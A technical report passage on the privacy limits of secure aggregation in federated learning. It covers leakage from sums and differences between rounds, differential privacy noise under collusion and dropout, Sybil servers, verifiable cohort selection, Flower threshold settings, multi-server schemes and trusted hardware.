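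The server treats the other clients' updates as noise and simulates the training many times to learn what this noise usually looks like. It then subtracts each candidate update from the real sum and chooses the one that leaves the more plausible remainder.

Ngo and colleagues tested the attack using only the first round of training, with 60, 70 or 90 clients in the sum. They used two small single-layer networks, one with 210 parameters that learned to sort about 30,000 records into two classes, and one with 7,850 that learned to recognise handwritten digits. On the smaller network, the server could keep both error rates (choosing the second candidate when the first was right, and the reverse) as low as 0.5% at the same time. It did even better on the larger network. Going from 60 to 90 clients made little difference.

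They explain this with a measure of how far apart the two candidates are relative to the noise. If d is the number of parameters, n the number of other clients and the length of each update is limited, then for the most different pair

Δ ≥ 2 · √(d/n).

An attacker who makes both errors equally often is wrong with probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With d = 210 parameters and n = 59 other honest clients, this is at most 3%. Keeping the error rate above 40% would take about 16 other honest clients per parameter, or 16 million for a model with a million parameters. Colluders and dropouts reduce n, but even without them, no real cohort comes close to that size.

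The experiment favours the attacker because the server already has both candidate updates, and because Ngo and colleagues searched up to 5,000 simulated updates for the pair that was easiest to tell apart. Adding or removing one record usually changes an update much less than those two differ, so a single record is harder to detect. The experiment also favours the clients in some respects, since their data are independent and the server sees only one round. The result shows that a sum does not protect every user in every case, but not that a server can usually tell who is in the data.

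The two studies are consistent, since both measures depend on the number of directions or parameters divided by the number of honest models. Each additional honest user hides every parameter a little better, but the little information revealed about each parameter adds up across a large model.

Reconstructing training examples from a sum is much harder than telling two updates apart. According to *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, gradient inversion works much less well as the number of participants and the batch size grow. A small group of hospitals has less of this protection, so it makes sense for them to test what they publish. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes such a test for a method that combines patient data from several institutions. The attacker checks how well the published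 result reconstructs a donor's data. A good fit suggests that the donor contributed, because contributors tend to fit better than others.

### Subtracting one round from another

In most systems the server sees thousands of sums, and Elkordy and colleagues found that leakage grew in proportion to the number of rounds. FedSGD leaked less per round than FedAvg but needed more rounds, so by the time it reached 85% accuracy on MNIST, it had leaked 0.11% of a user's data, compared with 0.058% for FedAvg.

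Sums over different cohorts can reveal much more. In the three-user example, suppose all three users take part in one round and only users 1 and 2 take part in the next. If the models stay the same, the server sees 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 and then 3 + 5 = 8. The difference is 2, which is user 3's model. The server learns it without anyone lying or colluding, even though each round is private by the definition.

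The server can recover a user's model even when the cohorts don't differ by just one user. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So et al., 2021) gives an example with three cohorts of two. The models of users 1 and 2 sum to 8, those of users 2 and 3 to 7, and those of users 1 and 3 to 5. Adding the first and third sums and subtracting the second leaves 6, which is twice user 1's model. Each round gives the server one equation in which the users' models are the unknowns. The paper proves that if the server picks a fixed share of the users at random each round, N rounds are almost always enough to recover all N models. If some users collude with the server, it needs fewer rounds because it already knows their models.

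This assumes that a user's model barely changes between rounds. If user 2's model changes from 5 to 6, the second sum is 9 and the difference is 1 instead of 2. The error is the total change in everyone else's models, so it tends to grow with the size of the cohort.

So and colleagues tested how much this matters with 40 users, eight of whom took part in each round, and a network for recognising handwritten digits. They waited until the shared model had settled, collected the results of 40 rounds, and computed the individual models that best fitted those results. The average squared error was 0.17% of the squared size of a model. But once training has settled, every user's model is close to the shared one, so a server that guessed the shared model for everyone might also get a small error. The figure therefore does not show how much the server learned about the differences between users'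 models.

Elkordy and colleagues' bound assumes nearly the opposite, that each user draws a fresh random batch every round. They suggest choosing only some users each round, so that each user's data is exposed less often. But if models hardly change, choosing different users each round makes the subtraction possible. Real training lies between the two cases. FedSGD on small random batches is closer to the first, and FedAvg on a fixed dataset late in training is closer to the second.

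A malicious server can hold the shared model fixed instead of waiting for the models to settle, as a curious server must. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Lam and colleagues in which the server sends the same parameters every round and uses outside information about who took part. They object that the attack also requires users to train on the same data each time, and that it fails in large phone systems, where most users take part only once. With a few thousand rounds and millions of phones, the server has far too few equations to recover individual updates.

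Organisations that take part in every round are more exposed. If the same five hospitals always finish, the server only ever sees their total. But if one drops out for a single round, the server can subtract that round's total from the previous one to estimate the missing hospital's model.

Other attacks look for patterns across many rounds without isolating an individual model. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* notes that someone who watches the shared model change can tell when examples with a certain property first appeared in the data. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) links properties to individual clients, such as having a particular record.

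### Users who always take part together

To prevent the subtraction, So and colleagues restrict which cohorts the server may choose. They divide the users into fixed groups, and in any round either everyone in a group takes part or nobody does. They call the group size T, but this report uses G because T is already the collusion threshold.

Suppose eight users are split into four pairs and each round takes four users. The server can choose any two pairs, giving six possible cohorts. No matter how it adds and subtracts the sums, users 1 and 2, who form a pair, always have the same weight, so it can isolate at most their total. This stays true if the models change between rounds, so here assuming constant models only makes the analysis more cautious.

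So and colleagues require equal weights because combining two users' models in every result would not be enough to protect them. A server that obtained 100 times user 1's model plus user 2's would know user 1's model almost exactly. So and colleagues also prove that any selection rule that meets this requirement must use such groups, and that no other rule allows more cohorts if each round takes at most half the users.

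The drawback is that one missing user keeps the whole group out. So and colleagues tested the rule with 120 users, 12 per round, training an image classifier on CIFAR10. Each user had a 10% to 50% chance of being unavailable. The third column shows the results of their formula for the simpler case in which every user is unavailable 30% of the time.

| Group size G | Possible cohorts | Rounds that can go ahead | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, uneven data |
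|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | about 10¹⁶ | nearly all | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| 3 | about 91,000 | nearly all | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 4,060 | 99% | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| 6 | 190 | 70% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| 12 | 10 | 13% | 55.7% | 37.7% |

Groups of up to six barely reduced accuracy. On uneven data they did slightly better than plain random selection, because the server gave priority to users who had taken part least often. Random selection with the same priority did even better, with 47.9% accuracy.

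The groups provide modest privacy. Over many rounds, the server may isolate the total for one group, so each user's model is hidden in a sum of G models rather than a sum over the whole cohort. With G = 6, the first term of the earlier leakage bound is about twice as large as for a cohort of 12.

So and colleagues consider only a curious server without colluding users. With colluders, each group must contain at least two honest users, which in the worst case requires a group size of G ≥ T + 2. To withstand 20 colluders, each group would need 22 members. If each member is unavailable 30% of the time, all 22 are available together in about one round in 2,500. Assigning users to groups at random makes smaller groups much safer, provided the colluders cannot choose their groups. With 20 colluders among 120 users and groups of six, the chance that a given honest user is grouped only with colluders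 is less than 1 in 10,000. The groups are fixed, so this assignment happens only once.

The rule also assumes that users become unavailable only before the server chooses the cohort. If someone drops out after that, the sum includes only part of a group. Users could prevent this by checking the list of survivors and treating everyone in an incomplete group as a dropout, but the round would then lose several models for each user who drops out.

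### Adding noise to the sum

Differential privacy limits what any result can reveal about one user, whatever the attacker does with it. Suppose that two datasets D₁ and D₂ differ only in the data of one user. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) is in S].

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A common weaker version adds a small number δ to this limit on the probability. In training, users scale down any update that exceeds a fixed length, which limits the influence of each one, and then random noise is added. Because the guarantee holds for every result, it also covers what can be learned by subtracting one round's sum from another's, though the privacy loss adds up over the rounds in which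 a user takes part.

A count needs much more noise if users add it themselves than if a trusted server does. *Towards Sparse Federated Analytics* (Bagdasaryan, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) studies maps of where people are, which the server builds by counting phones in each area. Suppose 10,000 phones each report whether they are in a certain area. By the paper's formula, a trusted server has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the count to achieve ε = 1. If users don't trust the server, each can add that much noise to their own answer, which is called local differential privacy. The total noise then has a standard deviation of about 136.

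With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, so each user can add a small part of the noise, an approach called distributed differential privacy. If each of the 10,000 users adds a ten-thousandth of the variance, the total has the same standard deviation of 1.4 as with a trusted server. Masked values are whole numbers that wrap around, so the noise must also consist of whole numbers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues draw each user's share from a distribution chosen so that the shares add up to exactly the required noise. The wraparound doesn't weaken privacy, because anyone could wrap the noisy total afterwards.

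One user's noise offers almost no protection by itself. In this example, only about one user in 11,000 adds nonzero noise. The privacy guarantee therefore depends on the secure aggregation protocol, and *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) states that the guarantee holds under the protocol's security assumptions. If more than T users collude and the server can unmask individual uploads, the noise barely hides those uploads.

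### How T and D determine the noise

Even T or fewer colluders can reduce the noise in the sum by leaving out their share, or by adding it and telling the server its value, which the server then subtracts. Noise from users who drop out before uploading never reaches the sum. Only honest users who upload are certain to contribute noise that the coalition cannot remove.

Suppose the sum needs noise with variance σ², and that up to T = 20 of the N = 100 users collude and up to D = 30 drop out. Only 100 − 20 − 30 = 50 honest users are certain to remain, so each user must add noise with variance σ²/50, twice what would be needed if all 100 users' noise counted. In general, each user adds noise with variance σ²/(N − T − D).

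The literature usually treats the two corrections separately. In *Secure Stateful Aggregation*, Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues divide the noise by 1 − γ if a fraction γ of the users may be corrupt. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divide it by 0.95 if up to 5% may drop out. Multiplying both corrections in the example would give 1/(0.8 × 0.7), or about 1.8 times the original noise. That is too little, because it assumes that colluders drop out as often as everyone else, when in the worst case they all stay.

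| What happens | Noise variance in the sum | Variance the coalition cannot remove |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody colludes or drops out | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| 20 users collude, nobody drops out | 2σ² | 1.6σ² |
| 20 users collude, 30 honest users drop out | 1.4σ² | σ² |
| The same, but each user adds only σ²/100 | 0.7σ² | 0.5σ² |

In this table the colluders add their noise and reveal it to the server. In a round without dropouts, the standard deviation of the noise is 1.4 times what the privacy target requires, which lowers the model's accuracy. Leaving out the correction weakens privacy. If the intended noise makes an attacker who compares two updates wrong 31% of the time, halving the noise variance reduces this to 24%.

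The noise each user must add rises steeply with T. With 30 dropouts and 50 colluders, each user must add five times the original amount. With 30 dropouts and 69 colluders, only one honest user is certain to remain, so each user must add the full σ². That is as much as local differential privacy requires, so secure aggregation no longer reduces the noise.

The calculation also assumes that a round with more than 30 dropouts fails. In SecAgg, this requires a reconstruction threshold of t = 70. With t = 51, the server could still complete the round after 49 dropouts, and the sum might then contain the noise of only 31 honest users, with a variance of 0.62σ². Bagdasaryan and colleagues recommend planning the noise for the largest number of dropouts the protocol allows, so that the server gets either a sum with enough noise or nothing.

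Vithana, Calmon and colleagues propose a method without such a sharp limit. Each user adds Gaussian noise that partly cancels with other users' noise and sends a single message, with no recovery step. If everyone responds, the result is as accurate as with a trusted server. If some users drop out, the noise they would have cancelled stays in the sum. With 100 users and 30 dropouts, the paper's formulas, ignoring constant factors, give a squared error roughly 30% of that of local differential privacy but about 20 times that of secure aggregation. If more users collude than planned, privacy declines gradually instead of collapsing as it does in SecAgg.

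Some projects use secure aggregation without noise. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* acknowledges that secure aggregation protects strictly less than differential privacy, but notes that it does not reduce the model's accuracy. *FPLIER* (2026), a method for analysing biomedical data across institutions, relies on secure aggregation and uses experiments to find settings that seem safe enough, because strong privacy may require noise that spoils the results. Leaving out noise is understandable for small groups with large models, where noise does the most damage, but that is also where the sums leak the most. The experiments cover only the attacks that somebody has tried.

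### Noise that cancels over time

Accuracy drops further because the shared model accumulates noise from every round. If each sum has independent noise with variance σ², the accumulated noise has variance 1,000σ² after 1,000 rounds.

Tree aggregation, a method from 2010, reduces this by adding noise to blocks of rounds. The total after seven rounds, for example, consists of a block of four, a block of two and a single round, so it includes three noise terms instead of seven. Each round belongs to several blocks, so each noise term has to be larger, but the variance still grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Newer methods use numerical optimisation to choose how to combine the noise, and do better still. According to Ball and colleagues, Google has used this approach for next-word prediction on its keyboard, but users had to trust the server because what Google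 itself saw of the training was not differentially private.

Ordinary secure aggregation cannot easily let later cohorts cancel noise that earlier cohorts added, because nobody is allowed to know what that noise was. In the protocol by Ball and colleagues, the server stores encrypted totals, including totals of noise. Users in the current cohort hold shares of the decryption key and pass new shares to the next cohort before they leave. Together, the users in a cohort can decrypt a chosen combination of the stored totals, but not any single total. For 1,000 rounds with cohorts of 1,000 users, each user sends 449 kilobytes for a vector of 100,000 16-bit numbers, which would take 200 kilobytes without encryption.

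The security proof assumes that corrupt users follow the protocol and make up at most a fixed fraction of any cohort. Ball and colleagues suspect that the protocol also withstands a malicious server if a trusted directory lists the users' keys and the server cannot control who takes part. They call these very big assumptions in practice and leave resistance to fake users for future work.

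## Whether the colluders really number at most T

SecAgg's theorem for a curious server applies only if fewer than t users collude with the server. The protocol cannot count the colluders, because a user who follows every step and later hands over their secrets sends the same messages as an honest user. "At most T" is therefore an assumption about the people and devices in the cohort. Whether it holds depends on who can become a user, who chooses the cohort and how the operator sets the threshold.

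### Users the server invents

A phone in SecAgg identifies the other users only by a list of public keys that the server sent. If the list has 99 entries, a malicious server could have generated all 99 key pairs itself. The phone would then share every mask with the server and encrypt its secret shares to keys that the server holds, so the server could remove all the masks and read the phone's model. In this Sybil attack, where one party poses as many, the coalition has 99 user identities even though no real user colludes.

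To stop a malicious server from impersonating users, Bonawitz and colleagues assume a public-key infrastructure (PKI), a service that ties public keys to identities, in their proof. Each user registers a signing key on a public bulletin board, which accepts a key only from its owner, and then signs messages with that key. Alternatively, the proof can assume a semi-malicious server, which forwards the users' real keys before it starts to deviate from the protocol. The 2026 protocol for brain recordings by Rajabi and Toorani also has an honest setup phase, in which clients register their keys with the server. Its Merkle tree cannot show that a registered key belongs to a real hospital.

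A bulletin board stops the server from impersonating real users, but not from inventing fake ones. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a server that registers as many fake clients as a round needs and tells each real client that these are the others in the round. Every signature would be valid, so the PKI must also limit how many identities one party can obtain. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Hong Kong Post, which asks for personal identification before it issues a certificate to an individual. Five hospitals could exchange keys in person. Phone users are harder to verify, since few people would show an identity document to get better word suggestions. The company behind the phone platform could vouch for its devices, but for Google's keyboard on Android, that company also runs the server.

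Device attestation is a less demanding check, in which a service confirms that a request comes from a genuine device or unmodified app. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that each request from Google's keyboard carried an attestation token to protect against botnets. The server verified the token with another internal Google service. This protects Google from outsiders with fake phones, but users get no evidence about one another. Even if users could check the tokens themselves, a server operator could buy real phones and use them as colluding users.

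Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) report in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning* that Google researchers placed 189 Sybil devices in the keyboard's training system for a research project. That is enough to fill every other place in a target's cohort of up to 190, but less than 3% of a cohort of 6,500. In the attack that Boenisch and colleagues describe, the Sybils contribute zeros, so the sum contains only the target's update and the target's own small share of the noise. The server does this in a few rounds and trains normally in the others, which makes the attack hard to notice. They suggest that two or three colluding employees might be enough, because that is roughly how many people it takes to approve a code change. They conclude that users should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise to protect themselves.

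### What a random draw gives

If colluders are a small part of a large population and each cohort is drawn at random, a cohort will rarely contain many of them. For example, if 1% of a million users collude and each round takes 100 users, a round includes one colluder on average. The table shows how often a round has more than T colluders, for different values of T.

| T | Chance that one round has more than T colluders | Chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 rounds |
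|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8% | nearly certain |
| 5 | 0.05% | 41% |
| 7 | 0.0008% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.0000006% | 0.0006% |

A threshold of 5 fails in only about one round in 1,900, but it has a 41% chance of failing at least once over a full training run. A threshold of 10 is enough for both a single round and a full run. SecAgg with t = 51 withstands 50 curious colluders in a cohort of 100, so it has a very large margin when the cohort is drawn at random. The smaller thresholds matter for quantities that rise with T, such as the noise each user adds.

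The table does not apply if the server chooses the cohort. With 10,000 colluders in the population, it could place 101 users at once in separate cohorts, each with 99 colluders. It needs only those 99 to expose one user, however large the honest majority. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) says users must trust the server not to simulate fake devices or favor ones it has compromised. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) calls this a biased selection attack and considers a server that otherwise follows the training protocol honestly.

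### Selection that users can check

In Lotto, the system by Jiang and colleagues, each user works out whether they have been selected, and the others verify it. The tool is a verifiable random function. It takes a secret key and an input and returns a number that looks random, together with a proof that the number is correct. Anyone with the matching public key can check the proof, and each key and input allow only one number. To select s users from a population of n, a round works as follows:

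1. The server announces the round number and n. Each user refuses to continue if n is below a fixed minimum.
2. Each user applies the function to the round number. Users whose result falls in the lowest α·s/n of the range report it with the proof. The factor α, about 1.3, makes it likely that at least s users qualify.
3. The server picks s of these candidates and sends the list, with all the numbers and proofs, to everyone on it.
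4. Each user checks every proof, checks that the list has exactly s entries, and signs it. The users continue only if they have all signed the same list.

Suppose the server invites only its 10,000 colluders and one target. Each colluder qualifies with probability 1.3 × 100/1,000,000, so on average 1.3 of them do. The server cannot fill a list of 100, so the target refuses to continue.

The server can still cheat in step 3 by discarding only honest candidates, which raises the colluders' expected share from 1% to at most about 1.3%. The chance of more than 5 colluders then rises from 0.05% to as much as 0.22% in one round, and from 41% to as much as 89% at least once in 1,000 rounds. With T = 10, the chance of exceeding T at least once in 1,000 rounds is still only about 1 in 7,000. Getting an average of 50 colluders into a cohort would take about 385,000 registered identities, compared with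 50 without Lotto. Lotto therefore defends against Sybils better than a PKI alone, because the attacker must control a share of the whole population instead of a share of one cohort.

The selection method also affects the noise. For a handwriting dataset and a fixed amount of noise, Jiang and colleagues calculate a privacy loss of ε = 1.8 with Lotto and ε = 265 if the server can choose colluders who leave out their noise.

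Users reject a round number that the server has used before, but the protocol does not require the numbers to be consecutive. A server that holds its colluders' keys could therefore test future round numbers in advance until it found one that selects many colluders. In the example, it could expect to find a round with more than 10 colluders after about seven million attempts. Users could prevent this by accepting only the next number in order.

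Lotto also depends on the PKI, which generates the users' keys for the random function. Colluders who chose their own keys could keep trying until they found keys that got them selected often. In tests with 100 to 700 clients on cloud machines, Lotto lengthened training rounds by less than 10% and added less than 1% to network traffic.

A simpler method is for everyone to compute the selection from public information. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* assigns clients to clusters with a public hash function of the round number, so every participant can verify the assignment. But the server can compute the assignments for all future rounds. Jiang and colleagues considered a similar version of Lotto and preferred secret keys, because a server that knows in advance when a target will take part can prepare for that round.

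Many operators prefer not to pick the cohort at random, because fast phones with useful data train the model sooner. Lotto lets the server remove the worst users first and then draws at random from the rest. Capping these removals also limits the colluders' share of the remaining users. If 5% of the population colludes and the server may remove up to 75%, it can remove only honest users and raise the colluders' share to 20%.

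### Turning a software setting into T and D

Flower is an open-source framework for federated learning. According to Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols*, it offers SecAgg and SecAgg+. The operator of a SecAgg round sets one main privacy parameter, `reconstruction_threshold`, which is t. A whole number means that many shares, and a fraction means a proportion of the cohort. Flower's *SecAggWorkflow* explains that a higher value gives better privacy and less tolerance for dropouts, but it does not express either as a number of users. As before, T = t − 1 and D = N − t. For a cohort of 100:

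| `reconstruction_threshold` | t | Colluders T, curious server | Dropouts D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 59 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 89 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 |

The settings in the last two rows are easy to get wrong. In Flower's *Source code for flwr.server.workflow.secure_aggregation.secaggplus_workflow*, a threshold of 1 means 100% of the shares, while 2 means two shares, so changing the setting from 1 to 2 moves it from the strictest value to the weakest. The software accepts both, but with a threshold of 2, any two users who help the server can expose everyone else.

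At 0.6, 59 colluders and 40 dropouts would leave one honest model in the sum, so the useful limit is 58 colluders if all 40 dropouts may occur. D also seems to apply only to users who leave after the sharing step, because the code stops the round unless the server has t shares for every selected client, and a client who leaves earlier has not sent any.

SecAgg+ adds a second parameter, `num_shares`, which sets how many shares each user's secrets are split into. A user keeps one share and sends the others to neighbours. With 100 users, a `num_shares` of 0.4 gives 40 shares, which the software raises to 41 because it needs an odd number, so each user has 40 neighbours. A `reconstruction_threshold` of 0.51 applies to these 41 shares and gives t = 21. The same setting protects against any 50 colluders in SecAgg, but against any 20 in SecAgg+. Against larger coalitions, the protection depends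 on a random choice of neighbours. The server's code does shuffle them, but users cannot check that the operator runs that code.

These figures are all for a curious server. Flower's four-stage workflow has no signed survivor list, and clients receive one another's public keys from the server without signatures. *Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning in Flower* (Li, de Gusmão and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier implementation, also assumes a server that follows the protocol. The server also selects the cohort, so a hospital that joins a Flower project has to ask the operator for N and both settings and trust the answer.

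### What Google has disclosed

Zhang and colleagues say that Google's secure aggregation protected users if the server and "a sufficiently large number of the participants" behaved honestly, but they do not give the number. By June 2023, Google had used the protocol in a small model that triggers corrections for English users, and had launched a next-word predictor for US English trained with both secure aggregation and noise. Access controls, code reviews and approval by several people protected the rest of the system. Code reviews also enforced minimum cohort sizes, so T depends on company procedure as well as cryptography.

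The 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues gives cohort sizes, noise levels and privacy budgets for models trained with the older system, but no collusion threshold, so nobody outside Google can work out T for those models from the published figures. Phone owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their phones to see whether it applied secure aggregation, but they could not verify what the server did. Google has since moved both tasks to protected hardware. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a production system for usage statistics, and Daly and colleagues describe one for training the keyboard's models. Google now publishes the list of programs that may read the data.

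### Several servers instead of many users

Users need not guard one another's secrets if they can split their data between servers that do not cooperate. In *Prio* (2017), each user cuts a value into random pieces that add up to it and sends one to each server. With two servers and the running example, wrapped at 17:

| User | Local model | Piece for server A | Piece for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
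| 1 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Each server adds up its pieces and publishes the total. Then 13 + 14 = 27, which wraps to 10. Each server's pieces are random numbers that, on their own, reveal nothing about the models.

With s servers, privacy holds if at least one is honest, so the limit on collusion becomes s − 1 servers instead of T users. Any number of users may also collude, because they hold no pieces of other people's data. Users can leave after sending their pieces, but computing the sum requires a total from every server. A company could run all the servers itself, but this would protect users only from an intruder who breaks into some of them. *Prio* suggests that an app store could run one server and the app's developer the other. The two servers would need to stay independent even if, for example, one company bought the other.

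Splitting the data between two servers does not remove Sybils. If the sum contains one real user and 99 fake ones, its total reveals the real user's value even if both servers follow the protocol. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), a two-server design based on *Prio*, therefore adds anonymous device authentication that limits each device to one contribution per collection, so each fake user requires a separate authenticated device.

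Some multi-server designs keep a threshold for users. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rate Region for Multi-server Secure Aggregation with User Collusion*, give each server its own group of users and protect against any single server that colludes with up to T users from any group. Their guarantee does not cover two servers that pool what they know. It also relies on a trusted authority to hand out keys, and every user must respond. With S servers and V users per server, the authority needs at least

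min(S + V + T − 2, S·V − 1)

model lengths of random numbers. For ten servers with ten users each and T = 30, that is 48. Each additional colluder costs one more model length until the total reaches 99.

A single number T treats every group of that size as equally likely to collude. *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a list of the coalitions that the protocol must withstand and a list of the inputs it must protect. This suits organisations better than phones, because a designer may know which organisations are more likely to collude. Three hospitals with the same owner, for example, are a more plausible coalition than three competitors. If the designer leaves a coalition off the list, the protocol guarantees no privacy against it.

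### Trusting the hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it runs. In Google's new system, a group of TEEs called the key service holds the encryption keys. Before uploading, a phone checks that the key service's software and a policy listing the permitted programs appear in a public log. It then ties its encrypted data to that policy, and the key service gives decryption keys only to TEEs that run a listed program.

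The privacy guarantee here does not depend on T, because the program inside the TEE adds the noise, not the users, and the amount stays the same however many users are fake. If the program is correct and the hardware works, even an operator who controls every other phone learns only what the differential privacy guarantee allows about the remaining one. This solves the problem of fake users, which neither a PKI nor verifiable selection solves completely.

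Operators could try to weaken the noise by restarting training and averaging several noisy versions of the same result. The key service prevents this by recording the latest release. In an example by Daly and colleagues, the program releases a model every 10 rounds and fails during round 206. A new run may resume from states saved in rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because that would release the model from round 200 again.

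Using a TEE replaces the assumption of at most T colluders with the assumptions that AMD or Intel processors protect their contents, that the published programs work as described, and that someone reads them. A failure is also worse, because a broken TEE could expose the training data itself from every phone whose keys have not expired, while more than T colluders in one SecAgg round can expose that round's local models. But outsiders can examine the programs and the hardware, and they cannot count colluders.

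Some hardware designs also use the users to check the server. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), clients audit a TEE. The server proposes candidates, but the TEE picks the auditors from them at random and stops if the server proposes too few. The chance of picking a bad group again depends on the share of corrupt clients. With 20 auditors and a majority vote, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ if 5% of the clients are corrupt, and 1.7% if 30% are.
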